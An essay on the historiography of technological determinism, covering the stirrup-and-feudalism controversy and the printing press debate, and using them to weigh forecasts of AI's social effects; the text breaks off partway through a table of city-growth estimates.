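# What the historiography of technological determinism teaches about forecasting AI's social effects

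## What does it mean to say that a technology caused a social order?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians, sociologists and economists have argued about it since Karl Marx, mostly in relation to particular social orders. A social order is a lasting arrangement of power, work, family or belief, such as feudal landholding or early marriage. This debate matters to forecasters because they often predict the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) by reasoning from earlier machines.

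A recent essay in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes a typical case that AI will reshape society. The essayist reasons that "major technological leaps have always transformed how people organize, live, and work," and supports this with six sentences of history. In this account, the stirrup enabled conquest, cannon and better ships and navigation made global empires possible, and printing helped trigger both the Reformation and the Thirty Years' War. Faster travel and communication extended family loyalty to the nation. Railways brought mobility but also a wartime rigidity that helped doom a generation in 1914, and the atomic bomb "arguably" kept the great powers at peace. The essayist then predicts that AI will bring, among other things, enormous firms alongside tiny ones with little in between, the end of privacy, and new religions.

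The verbs in that list vary in strength, and most of the individual claims are fairly modest. Saying that a technology enabled a conquest or helped trigger a war is weaker than saying it caused one. The general claim they are meant to support includes the word "always", and no list of this kind could support that, because it would leave out any technology that spread everywhere without changing the social order. The essayist also does not ask how the Reformation would have gone without presses. The essay is much less deterministic about privacy, where the essayist says that each society's norms will determine how intrusive AI becomes. The essayist does not explain why norms should govern privacy but not the size of firms.

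Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* draws the same kind of analogy. It argues that the press made information cheap and AI makes intelligence cheap, so AI should transform society more dramatically, though it grants that the press also brought slaughter and that its effects took about two centuries to work through. The book historian Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, called the underlying claim about the press a slogan and objected to the picture of history behind it, in which a sequence of machines lifts humanity from stage to stage. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes a general split between public figures and academic specialists. Nearly every influential American who discusses AI speaks of it as a force acting on Americans from outside, as US senator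 Bernie Sanders did in a 2025 lecture, while academic specialists mostly hold that societies shape their technologies.

### Strong and weak forms

In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1984) separated two claims that the word "determinism" conflates. The first is that technical change is the most important cause of social change. The second is that technical change is autonomous, meaning that it has no social causes. Strong determinism requires both claims. Weak determinism keeps a weaker version of the first, that technology puts pressure on a society or limits what it can do, and accepts that laws, prices and customs help determine which machines get built and what they end up doing.

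Either thesis can be true without the other. A government might order a surveillance system for political reasons and then find that it can no longer rule without it, in which case the technology has a social origin and a large social effect. Or inventors in five countries might develop the same gadget in the same decade, as though its invention were inevitable, and the gadget might leave property and family life unchanged. The political scientist Allan Dafoe built on this kind of distinction in 2015. He complained that "technological determinism" had become mostly a critic's term, used to dismiss claims without examining them, and proposed applying it to a family of claims that put comparatively more weight on technology's autonomy and on its power to shape society. On that usage, determinism is a matter of degree, and calling a forecast deterministic is not in itself an objection to it.

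The debate's motto comes from Marx, who wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", while the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. This is poor history. MacKenzie cites the medieval historian Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because a central water-mill made it easier to extract dues from the peasants who used it.

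It is doubtful that Marx was a determinist. In the passage readers usually cite, from a preface of 1859, the "forces of production" condition the rest of social life, which is technological determinism only if those forces are the same thing as technology. Even William Shaw, who defends the determinist reading, concedes that for Marx they include workers' skill and knowledge, so people are among the causes too. "Determine" is also ambiguous, since it can mean to compel or to set limits, as when a lease determines on a certain date. And when Marx later discussed machinery at length, in *Capital*, he argued that social relations had shaped the technology as industry became mechanised. MacKenzie's conclusion that strong determinism is very hard to attribute to Marx seems right, though others have used the motto independently of his wider argument.

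### Heilbroner's case for a soft determinism

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) took literally Marx's claim that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist, to test how much of it was true. He set aside war, political attitudes and daily life to focus on the economic order. He asked whether technology develops in a fixed sequence, and how exactly a mill could produce a particular kind of society.

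He answered yes to the first question. He argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage in a single sequence, and that no society can reach nuclear power without first passing through electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence: different people often make the same discovery at about the same time; technology advances in small steps, with no electrical experiments in the year 1500; and scientists can roughly predict what machines will be able to do decades ahead. He thought the sequence was constrained both by what a society knows and by what its industry can make. A steam engine, for example, needs iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy. That takes a metal-working industry, which in turn requires accumulated capital and a division of labour. Hero of Alexandria could make a steam-driven toy, but James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting a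 piston to fit when they tried to build profitable engines.

Heilbroner acknowledged that he knew of no empirical studies of whether technology develops along a single path, and that his evidence made the idea only plausible. The evidence supports less than he concluded from it. Electricity had to come before nuclear power, which shows that some inventions are prerequisites for others, but not that there is only one path. One of his footnotes quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying. Heilbroner used this count to show that inventions arrive in clusters, but it is equally good evidence that there were 21 ways to achieve flight once it became possible.

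Heilbroner's second answer is more useful. A technology needs a particular kind of labour force. The hand-mill, by which he meant late medieval technology in general, went with craftsmen who worked at home or in small shops, at hours that varied with the season. The steam-mill needed semi-skilled or unskilled operatives who worked in one building and started and stopped with the engine. A technology also needs a particular kind of supervision, so managers overseeing a workforce replaced masters who worked beside their men. The machine therefore appears to impose social relations, but Heilbroner qualified this because the Soviet Union had the factories and no capitalists. He concluded that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager.

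Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a term he borrowed from William James. He applied it to the future as well, arguing that nobody could tell whether a computer-based society would be capitalist or communist, but that it would certainly have technicians and bureaucrats. On this view, technology determines what kinds of jobs a society has but leaves its political order open. He also thought that society shapes technology, since the steam-mill was as much a product of the rising class of inventor-manufacturers as a cause of it. He limited the thesis to a historical period in which societies have released technical change but have only rudimentary means of controlling it. In such societies, he thought, technology feels like an outside force. If he is right, how deterministic a technology looks depends partly on how much public control there is over it.

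### The constructivist reply

In 1984, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker posed a sharper challenge in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*. They treated the design of a machine as the outcome of a social process, and their main technological example was the bicycle.

*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* sets out the method in a definite order. The researcher first identifies the relevant social groups, each made up of people who attach the same meaning to the object. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, these included producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists, and opponents of cycling. The bicycle meant different things to different groups, which Pinch and Bijker call "interpretative flexibility". Its danger was part of the appeal for athletic young men, while others stayed off because of it. Closure comes next, when the groups stop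 disagreeing and one design becomes the obvious one.

The air-filled tyre shows why closure need not mean that the best solution won. *The Social Construction*, teaching notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, describes how John Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. It was unpopular at first because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and because sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. But it turned out to be fast, and sporting cyclists cared about speed. The tyre won by solving a problem it had not been designed to solve, and by the end of the 1890s cyclists took it and the diamond-shaped frame for granted. Nobody in 1880 could have foreseen this path, though in hindsight it looks like steady progress towards the modern bicycle.

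This is strong evidence against the autonomy of technical change, but much weaker evidence against the other thesis, that machines make history. A design that cyclists and manufacturers negotiated may still have large effects once it is widely used. Constructivists won the professional argument nonetheless. According to the publisher's summary of *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994), a collection of thirteen essays, historians who look closely at where technologies come from generally find that they are social products, open to democratic control.

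In 1988 the historian Misa surveyed a decade of writing on technology and found two poles. Business historians stressed how technology had determined the structure of the modern firm, while labour historians described workers who blunted, altered or rejected the machines that managers brought in. Misa saw that the difference followed the scale of the study. Historians who take a macro perspective give machines a causal role, but micro studies do not, and Misa thought that they could not.

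Dafoe concluded that both camps may be right, each at its own scale, though a sceptic could conclude that the finding is an artefact of the method and that scholars find determinism or choice according to the scale they study. A close study of the bicycle shows quarrels about tyres, while a broad one shows diamond frames on every continent. Dafoe also suggested that choice might shrink at larger scales because economic and military competition removes the societies and firms that choose badly, an argument with enough problems to need separate treatment. The difference in scale is a problem for forecasting because claims about AI and the social order concern whole societies over decades, while most of the available evidence comes from particular offices and schools over months. A study in which one firm's employees adapted an AI tool to their own habits does not refute the large claim, nor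 can that firm predict its own future from a sweeping history of the steam engine.

### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose someone says that a machine caused a social order. That could mean any of four things.

Saying that a technology caused a social order could mean that the technology was necessary, so the order would not have come about without it. Heilbroner's counter-example, again from Gilfillan, is the typewriter. Engineers credited it with bringing women into offices, but Japan had women office workers and hardly used typewriters. The claim could also mean that the technology was sufficient, so that wherever it arrived, the order followed. The Soviet factories are a problem for that claim. A weaker claim is that the technology made the order more likely. The weakest is that it changed the timing, bringing forward an order that was already coming.

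Suppose that 100 of 200 similar towns get a new machine. After thirty years, 60 of the towns with the machine have abolished their craft guilds, compared with 30 of the towns without it. The machine doubled the probability of abolition. It was neither necessary, since 30 towns abolished their guilds without it, nor sufficient, since 40 towns had it and kept their guilds. After eighty years, 95 towns in each group have abolished their guilds. The machine had no lasting effect on whether guilds survived, but it made abolition happen sooner. Both findings are correct for their dates, so a forecast of a social effect needs to specify a date.

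Popular historians usually make a weaker causal claim, then reason as though they had shown that the technology was sufficient to cause the change. For example, "the press helped trigger the Reformation" means that the press made the Reformation more likely. Concluding from this that AI will transform society assumes that a sufficiently big technology is enough to do so by itself.

### Invention, adoption and use

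Several stages lie between a new technology and a social order, and determinist accounts tend to compress them. The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) spells out the logic: a new technology makes better products or more productive farming possible, people and organisations notice, and they invest to take advantage. This process can stall at many points.

Invention is the creation of the first working example of a technology, which may never spread. Hero's steam engine preceded the steam-mill by well over a thousand years. Adoption is the spread of a technology into use, and it depends on prices and institutions. Heilbroner's best example is the system of interchangeable parts, which the French introduced first and the English developed independently. It failed to catch on in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America because of government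 support, high wages and the absence of a guild tradition. Cheap labour generally slows the adoption of labour-saving machines, and slavery seems to have done so too.

A technology's effects also depend on how people use it after adopting it. American and Soviet managers ran similar plants under different systems of ownership, and in Misa's labour histories, workers changed what a machine did on the shop floor after management had bought it. Analysts may disagree by centuries about how quickly a technology took effect if one counts from its invention and another from its general adoption. It is easy to confuse the two with AI by treating a demonstration that a model can do a job, which is evidence of invention, as evidence of adoption.

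### Why the same technology can do nothing or everything

A social order may stay the same even after everyone adopts a new technology, because many social orders are equilibria. A social equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that lasts because each person does best by keeping to it while others do.

In an imaginary firm, each employee chooses between working at the office and working from home. Going in is worth 10 points if all their colleagues are there, and proportionally less if fewer are, minus 3 for the journey. Working from home is worth 9 points in comfort and saved time, minus a penalty for doing the job away from everybody else. The penalty is initially 7, so home is worth 2. If everyone else goes in, the office is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so nobody wants to stay at home. If everyone else is at home, the office is worth −3, so nobody wants to go in. Both patterns are equilibria, and which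 one the firm has depends on its past.

Now let better communications technology bring the cost down in two equal steps.

| Cost of working away from colleagues | Value of home | Value of office if all others go in | Share of colleagues who must be in for the office to be the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 7 | more than 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | more than 80% |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | no share is enough |

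The first step more than doubles the value of working from home and makes the office pattern easier to undo. Before, the pattern survived unless half the staff stayed away, and now a fifth staying away is enough to end it. But nobody changes behaviour, so an observer would report that the technology had no social effect. The second step is no bigger than the first, but it sends everyone home. Undoing the second step does not bring people back, because with the cost at 4 again and everyone at home, working from home is worth 5 and working in the office is worth −3.

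This is a toy model, and real people differ in what they want and in what they know about each other, which is the subject of threshold models of revolution. But it weakens the argument that AI will have bigger social effects than the printing press because it is a bigger change, since effects need not be proportional to causes. The City Journal essay argues that middle-sized organisations will wither because AI greatly reduces the costs of contracting and coordination. Falling costs may do that, or they may have no effect for years. To predict which, a forecaster would need to know both how far costs will fall and how close the present pattern is to breaking down.

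### Finding out what would have happened

Each of the four causal claims involves a counterfactual about what would have happened without the technology, or with a different use of it, and nobody can observe that directly. In *Technological or Media Determinism*, an essay on the history of communications, Chandler judged rigorous proof in this area "difficult if not impossible". That is probably still fair for a single unrepeated event such as the rise of feudalism. Where a technology reached some places before others, economists have more rigorous ways to test such claims.

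The best evidence that a technology caused a social change comes from a natural experiment, in which law, geography or accident gave some people the technology earlier than similar people. If a regulator licensed telephone exchanges in alphabetical order of town, historians could estimate the telephone's effects by comparing the towns from A to M with the towns from N to Z that were still waiting. This works only if the order of licensing was unrelated to other differences between the towns that could affect the result. If the regulator had quietly favoured prosperous towns, the differences between the two groups would mostly reflect prosperity.

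Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in places that got the technology with the change in places that had not yet got it. Suppose the share of women in paid work rises from 20% to 35% in towns with a telephone exchange, and from 25% to 32% in towns without one. The rise in the first group alone would suggest an effect of 15 percentage points, while the gap between the final figures would suggest 3. The method subtracts the second group's rise from the first's, 15 − 7, and gives 8. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without telephones. Researchers can make this more believable by showing that the two groups moved in parallel beforehand, but they can never check it directly.

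An instrumental variable affects who gets a technology, and affects the outcome only through that technology. Suppose engineers ran the first telephone line straight between two big cities, and towns that happened to lie on the way were 40 percentage points more likely to be connected than other towns. If the share of women in paid work is 4 points higher in those towns, and the line's route affected it only through telephones, then telephones raised it by 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points in the towns that got them because of the route. If a railway followed the same route, the estimate is unreliable because the railway could also have affected women's work.

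All these designs work well for finding out whether a technology made something more likely or made it happen sooner. But they miss changes to a whole social order, because they compare places within one society. If telephones in half the towns changed what the whole country thought about women working, the towns without telephones would change too, and subtracting their change from that of the towns with telephones would remove the effect the determinist had in mind.

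## Did the stirrup create feudalism?

Feudalism arose in Europe once, so nobody can run a difference-in-differences study on its origins. Historians can still check each step of an explanation for it. They did this most thoroughly with the claim that the stirrup created feudalism, which the American historian Lynn White Jr. made in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). In this debate, feudalism means that a lord grants land, called a fief, to a vassal in return for sworn loyalty and service as a mounted warrior.

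### White's chain of causes

White was revising an older theory. In the nineteenth century the German legal historian Heinrich Brunner argued that the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and Germany, turned to cavalry because of a Muslim invasion from Spain. In his account, their ruler, Charles Martel, fought the invaders near Poitiers in 732 and seized Church land to support mounted troops. White accepted the turn to cavalry and the seizures, but doubted that the Muslim threat was serious enough to make Martel reorganise a whole society and risk losing the Church's support (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Student Book Review*, 2016). Without a serious threat, White wrote, the story was "an extraordinary drama which lacks motivation" (quoted in Sloan, *The Stirrup Controversy*, a 1994 post to a medievalists' mailing list). He thought the stirrup supplied the motivation.

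His argument, which Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, sets out for students, has five steps:

1. The stirrup reached the Franks in the early eighth century.
2. A rider with his feet braced could tuck a lance under his arm and strike with the weight and speed of the horse, a technique called mounted shock combat.
3. In the 730s Charles Martel saw this before his contemporaries did, and moved his army from infantry towards cavalry.
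4. Warhorses were expensive, and the men who rode them needed land to keep them.
5. Martel granted that land in return for service, which made the riders vassals, and his successors spread the system over much of Europe.

White sometimes put this very strongly. Smith (2022), in *Stirrup Stir-Up*, quotes his statement that the stirrup made shock combat possible "immediately, without preparatory steps". But White wrote in the same book that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". With that caveat, he was claiming that the stirrup was close to necessary for feudalism, because without stirrups there would have been no knights, and without knights no feudalism. He was not claiming that it was sufficient, since somebody had to see what it was good for. Armoured lancers who managed without stirrups therefore contradict him, but a people who had stirrups and never became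 feudal does not.

An argument with five steps can be much less probable than any one of them. If a reader in 1962 thought each step was 80% likely, given the steps before it, the probability of the whole argument would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. White's case seemed stronger than that because he had rejected the other explanations he knew of. Arguing by elimination works only if the list of explanations is complete and the event really happened, and his critics came to doubt both.

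### When the stirrup arrived

White wanted historians to use archaeology, pictures and the history of words where written records are lacking, and he dated the stirrup this way. *The Diffusion of the Stirrup into Medieval Western Europe* (2008) recounts that in the early eighth century writers replaced the Latin verbs *insilire* and *desilire*, for leaping on and off a horse, with verbs for climbing up and down. This suggests that riders had something to step on. It is weak evidence about how they fought, because a rider needs only one stirrup to mount but two to brace himself.

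The earliest Western pictures of stirrups are later. An altar in Milan from around 840 shows two horsemen using them, and a St. Gall psalter from the second half of that century shows seven more. The military historian Matthew Bennett concluded from such pictures that the stirrup came into use in the West at least a century after the cavalry it was supposed to have created. That inference is shaky because artists of the period cared little for naturalism and were often slow to depict new equipment.

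Graves are better evidence. Hemming, in *Spread*, cites a count by the French historian Philippe Contamine for the eastern Frankish lands at the end of the seventh century. Of about 700 graves that apparently held warriors, 135 contained a horseman's equipment and only 13 contained stirrups. On these figures, about one horseman in ten had stirrups a few decades before Martel's supposed reform. Even this count could mislead, because the Franks gradually stopped burying goods with their dead as Martel's dynasty, the Carolingians, came to power. Graves with goods are therefore scarce for the period that matters most to White's thesis.

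Archaeologists have since moved the stirrup's arrival in Europe back by more than a century. White thought it came by way of the Islamic world after 700. Penn, Russell and Wilson (2021) write in *On the Roman-Byzantine adoption of the stirrup once more* that the Byzantine army adopted it in the late sixth century, and that most scholars think it learned of the device from the Avars, a steppe people settled in and around modern Hungary. Avar graves have yielded hundreds of stirrups, but archaeologists knew of at most seven from Byzantine territory, so few that one more could change their conclusions. Penn and colleagues added another, which excavators had found in 1990 on the floor of an ornamental pool at Aphrodisias, in modern Turkey. Later digging showed that it came from a layer of debris containing weapons and coins of 643/4, and it almost certainly dates from before 660. It is D-shaped,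 whereas Avar stirrups are typically apple-shaped, so Penn and colleagues suspect that the Byzantines drew on several models and experimented. The archaeologist Florin Curta regards similar D-shaped objects from Serbia as mere mounting aids.

Two Frankish graves in Germany from about 580 to 610 contained Avar-style stirrups, perhaps acquired as booty or gifts. The stirrup therefore reached Frankish territory over a century before Martel is supposed to have seen its potential, but it seems to have become routine equipment in Western Europe only in the eleventh century. The late adoption weakens White's thesis more than the early arrival does, because a device can be available long before anyone sees its potential, but a ruler can hardly rebuild an army around equipment that most of his horsemen lack.

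### Whether a lancer needed stirrups

White's second step is a physical claim, so people could test it. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, spent years reconstructing a Roman cavalry saddle from archaeological finds and published his first successful version in 1986. It had four stiffened horns, two that gripped the rider's thighs from the front and two that braced him from behind. Ann Hyland, a historian, professional rider and horse-trainer, then tested a reconstruction on her own horse. She reported in 1994 that a rider on such a saddle could use a thrusting spear effectively without stirrups, which the Romans never had.

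Hemming considers this conclusive proof that high-impact mounted combat does not require stirrups. It does refute the idea that only stirrups can give a rider a firm seat, but it is weaker evidence about fighting with the lance tucked under the arm. Hemming writes in *The Technological Advantages of the Stirrup* that a lancer fighting that way would fall without stirrups. A Roman saddle also doesn't show how secure a Frank was on a Frankish one. A trial in 2016 by Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell tested White's claim more directly by measuring the force of the blow. Stirrups increased it by less than 30%, while the improved saddles and lance supports of the fifteenth century doubled the energy that reached the target. If harder blows reorganised societies, the fifteenth-century improvements should have caused a much larger upheaval than the stirrup did.

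One version of the physical claim is compatible with all these trials. The historian Pamela Kyle Crossley has suggested that stirrups let rulers turn more men into cavalry, because stirrups help riders who are good but not outstanding. An experiment by an expert horsewoman is a poor test of that idea. Penn and colleagues say most scholars now think that stirrups, in Philip Rance's words, "probably made easier what was already possible", and Crossley's suggestion fits that view.

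Shock combat also came too late to fit White's argument. Hyland suggests it was first used in Western Europe at the Battle of Lechfeld in 955, more than two centuries after Martel's death. Other historians credit the Normans of the late tenth or eleventh century, and some think the technique took its full form only in the First Crusade, which began in 1096. The Bayeux Tapestry, from about 1080, shows some Norman knights without stirrups. Of those with stirrups, some tuck their lances under the arm, while others throw them or stab downwards. In the 1140s, after the technique had matured, the Byzantine princess Anna Comnena wrote that a Frank on horseback "would even make a hole in the walls of Babylon".

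She was exaggerating what cavalry could do to anything solid. Gassmann (2018) points out in *Combat Training for Horse and Rider in the Early Middle Ages* that horses will not willingly run into an obstacle, so a charge worked against infantry who were already scattered or fleeing, or who broke at the sight of it. The standard advice was not to charge a tight, disciplined formation. Even a perfected lance charge would not have made foot soldiers obsolete.

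### The armies of Charles Martel

Evidence from written sources did the most to end the debate among specialists. In 1970 D. A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published separate articles that compared White's account with the surviving texts. Bachrach went through White's points one by one and, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, argued that Martel's armies made little use of the stirrup. When the historian Kelly DeVries surveyed the controversy in 1992, neither White nor anyone else had answered the two articles.

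Martel's Franks all fought on foot at Poitiers in 732. By itself, this is weak evidence against White, who placed the reform in the 730s, because Martel may have reformed his army after the battle. The broader record is stronger evidence against him. Gassmann concludes that European armies had fielded true cavalry continuously since late antiquity, and that a well-trained Carolingian soldier could fight mounted or on foot as needed. In 891, long after the supposed revolution, an East Frankish king attacked entrenched Vikings on foot because the terrain made this necessary. Contamine accepted that cavalry had become more important by the late eighth century, but he preferred "a version of the facts which stresses the slowness of the evolution".

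White was trying to explain a sudden, urgent demand for horsemen. If demand instead grew slowly over several generations, from a base that had never disappeared, historians don't need the stirrup to explain it.

### From horses to vassals

The last two steps, from horses to land and from land to vassals, are claims about society, and historians tested them mainly by looking at other societies with cavalry. Sloan complained that White had ignored armoured cavalry that fought well without stirrups long before 700, and armoured cavalry that had stirrups after 700 in societies without feudalism. Persian and Roman armies both had armoured cavalry without stirrups. White had dismissed the earliest armoured horsemen as essentially archers in armour, but a late Roman source describes one charging with a lance that hung from straps around the horse, so he only had to guide it. If that description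 is accurate, ancient cavalry could absorb the impact without stirrups.

The Byzantines had stirrups and armoured lancers in a professional army. At the end of the seventh century a Muslim governor in Khurasan, in and around what is now eastern Iran, ordered his troops to adopt iron stirrups, although many Arabs despised the older leather loops as a sign of weakness. Bulgars and Magyars rode into Europe with stirrups and fought mostly as archers. White's caveat about the open door allows for all these cases. But if most societies that adopted the stirrup did not become feudal, the stirrup cannot explain much about why the Franks did.

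The causation could also run the other way, with powerful lords or weak kings leading to the rise of cavalry. The German historian Hans Delbrück argued in 1900 that good infantry needs discipline and teamwork, which Frankish society did not foster. Its warriors saw themselves as individual heroes, so they chose the most powerful equipment for fighting alone. Stephen Morillo argues that training infantry to a high standard takes a strong central state, whereas landed warriors who already own horses can train their sons at home. He finds similar rural elites in medieval Japan and China. Other military historians trace feudalism to the Viking and Magyar raids of the ninth and tenth centuries, which made local defence urgent.

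None of these rivals has been tested as rigorously as White's thesis, and the comparisons behind them are loose, but they do show that his list of candidates was incomplete.

### The charge of technical determinism

The most famous attack on the book is "Technical Determinism", a 1963 joint review by Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton. Sawyer dealt with the stirrup and Hilton with White's chapter on the plough. Sawyer's main objection was that the stirrup "made new methods possible, not inevitable", and so could not explain the changes by itself. White had said almost the same thing about the open door. The disagreement was really over whether he had kept to that view, since elsewhere he wrote of things happening "inevitably".

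The historian Alex Roland returned to the dispute in 2003 and sided with White on this point, arguing that critics had missed or dismissed his careful qualifications. The Spectator (1962) had done the same, telling its readers that White wanted them to see feudalism "produced by the invention of the stirrup", though White's own prose encouraged that reading. Hemming, in *Sources & Suggestions for Further Research*, reports Roland's suggestion that some of the hyperbole comes from the chapter's origin as a public lecture. Roland still recommended the book, with warnings. On this view, White's question and method survive. Historians now routinely use objects, images and words to study people who left few texts, and archaeologists used this kind of evidence to correct his dates.

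White himself became more guarded. In his 1971 essay *Cultural Climates and Technological Advance in the Middle Ages*, he wrote that historical explanation is seldom a matter of "one billiard ball striking another". But he still proposed a chain of causes in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (1974). There he suggested that the spinning wheel made linen cheaper, which made rags for paper plentiful, and that cheap paper left the scribe's wages as the main cost of a book, which made printing worth inventing. This time he admitted that he had no proof for one of the links, the continuing fall in the price of paper. He also doubted that even the keenest thirteenth-century analyst could have foreseen what followed from cheaper paper.

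### Why only half the thesis could fail outright

Hemming's distinction between testable and interpretive claims explains why only part of the argument was settled. The claim that a mounted warrior needs stirrups for a firm seat could be tested physically, as Connolly did by rebuilding a saddle, and it failed. The claim that military technology helped produce a new social structure depends on how historians interpret scattered texts and finds, because nobody can observe the Carolingian kingdom without stirrups. Refuting the first claim also rules out only the explanations that depend on it. If stirrups did not make shock combat possible in the 730s, they might still have contributed to feudalism later, for example by increasing the number of men who could serve on horseback.

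Feudalism, the supposed outcome, is also hard to define and date. In 1974 the American historian Elizabeth A. R. Brown attacked "feudalism" as a construct that distorts the evidence, and many medievalists now avoid the word. Those who keep it disagree about what happened and when. White meant grants of land for mounted service, which he thought began in the eighth century. Historians who speak of a "feudal revolution" usually mean that local lords took over royal powers to tax, judge and raise troops, and they place this around the year 1000. If feudalism began around then, Charles Martel's reforms came about two and a half centuries too early to be the immediate cause. But the later date is much closer to the period when stirrups became common, so a determined defender could revive a version of the thesis just by redefining feudalism.

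Hyun Jin Kim argues that many early medieval political structures in Europe came from Inner Asia with the steppe peoples who arrived from the fifth century on. If he is right, contact with the steppe could have brought both the stirrup and some of the social ties that White attributed to it, and the two would appear together even though neither caused the other.

### The thesis after its refutation

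The 1970 articles settled little outside the specialist literature. In an undated radio essay for the University of Houston, Lienhard said that fiefdoms, armoured knights and horse-driven farming "all rode in on this little invention". The university's later broadcast *Revisiting Stirrups* acknowledged the book's errors but still ranked it among the two most significant works of history since the Second World War. In 1997 the military historian Matthew Strickland still felt the need to warn fellow specialists against using the lance charge as a *deus ex machina* to explain social change.

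Hemming quotes a 2021 edition of a well-regarded undergraduate textbook, *Medieval Europe: A Short History* by Judith Bennett and Sandy Bardsley, which repeats most of White's chain. The stirrup, they write, "made it possible for a soldier to fight with confidence on a horse". On their account, armies then came to depend on cavalry, and fighting, which free men had once combined with farming, became a career. The new professionals needed lords to support them, and vassalage met that need. Hyland had tested the first of these claims on horseback almost thirty years earlier. Bennett and Bardsley warn students about the problems with the word "feudalism" in the paragraph just before, but they still present the stirrup as the cause of these changes.

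## Did the printing press cause the Reformation and modern science?

Claims about the printing press are easier to test than claims about the stirrup. European printing spread from one known workshop, which Johannes Gutenberg ran in Mainz around 1450, and it reached some cities decades before others. Economists have used those gaps to estimate how the press affected city growth and the Reformation, in which Protestant churches broke with Rome after 1517. The case that the press caused modern science still rests mainly on historians' accounts of how particular scholars worked.

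### Eisenstein's case for a printing revolution

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein set the terms of the debate in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She asked what scholars could do after printing that they could not do before. Part of her answer was dissemination. By 1500 printers had produced perhaps eight million books, which she thought might exceed the output of scribes over the previous thousand years. *What is an Incunabulum?*, a popular account, puts the figure at about 20 million. Either way, a scholar who once had to travel between libraries could now compare many texts at one desk.

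Printing also standardised texts. Two scribes copying the same table of star positions would make different mistakes, whereas readers of a printed edition in Kraków and Lisbon had nearly the same table on the same page. Eisenstein cited errata lists as evidence, since a printer could tell every owner of a book which line on which page was wrong, and no scribe could do that. Finally, print made texts last. Manuscripts tended to get worse as scribes copied from copies, and many disappeared. Once hundreds of printed copies were in circulation, scholars could work on improving a text instead of trying to recover it.

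She thought all this changed religion because Luther's quarrel with the Church became public across Germany within months and stayed in print. People could also follow a cause through reading, even if nobody in their parish preached it. In astronomy, her best example is the Dane Tycho Brahe, who as a young man checked printed tables based on Ptolemy and on Copernicus against the sky and found both inaccurate. Neither Copernicus nor Brahe had a telescope, and Eisenstein thought their access to books explained a good deal of what they achieved, though she called printing "an agent" of change, not the only one.

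### Johns's reply

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), a study mostly of the London book trade, the historian Adrian Johns attacked the idea that printing produced fixed, standard texts. London printers pirated each other's work and corrected sheets halfway through a print run, then bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together. Readers often could not tell whether the author had approved a book. Johns argued that people had to make books trustworthy. The Stationers' Company, the London printers' guild, kept a register of who had the right to print what, and the Royal Society licensed books and recorded the dates of discoveries. On this view, guilds, societies and readers made texts fixed, and the press could have existed for centuries without that happening.

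Eisenstein and Johns debated the question in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. Eisenstein, in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, complained that Johns had concentrated on one country and said little about what books were like before printing, which left him without a baseline. Johns, in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, answered that she credited print with qualities that people had to work to give it. He added that the idea of a "printing revolution" was a later invention that owed much to the age of the French Revolution.

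Johns is right that printing did not make texts reliable by itself. But Eisenstein was comparing print with manuscripts, and a careless edition of a thousand copies still gave a thousand readers nearly the same text. Unreliable printing is hardly an objection to the claim about the Reformation, because a pirated sermon by Luther spread his ideas about as well as an authorised one. It is a serious objection to the claim about science, where a wrong digit in a table can ruin a calculation.

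### Early presses and the growth of cities

Economists have found no effect of the press in figures for productivity or income per head, and Gregory Clark called its economy-wide effect "unmeasurably small". This is unsurprising. If people spent a thousandth of their income on books, the two-thirds fall in book prices between 1450 and 1500 would have saved them less than a tenth of 1% of their income.

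Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, objected that this sum leaves out the value of what readers learned. From the 1480s, printers sold many arithmetic books for merchants, with worked problems on interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. A merchant who mastered them gained far more than he saved on the price of the book. Dittmar expected these gains to be local, because books were heavy and vulnerable to damp. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. National averages would therefore obscure the difference between cities that benefited and cities that did not.

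Nobody has income figures for individual cities in this period, so Dittmar used population. Deaths outnumbered births in cities, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, which makes growth a reasonable sign of prosperity. Dittmar identified 205 cities that had a press by 1500, about one in nine of the historic cities in the countries concerned. After controlling for size, ports, rivers, universities, political capitals and similar advantages, he found that cities with early presses grew about 20% more than the others between 1500 and 1600. They had not grown significantly faster between 1400 and 1500.

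He also ran a version of difference-in-differences on 202 cities with population figures for every century from 1300 to 1800. The table converts his estimates to percentages, with the fourteenth century as the baseline.

| Period | Extra growth of early print cities, all cities | Ports only | Cities without ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 9% | 31% | −4% |
| **1500–1600** | **40%** | **301%** | 11% |
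| 1600–1700 | 14% | **108%** | −1% |
| 1700–1800 | 21% | **132%** | 0% |

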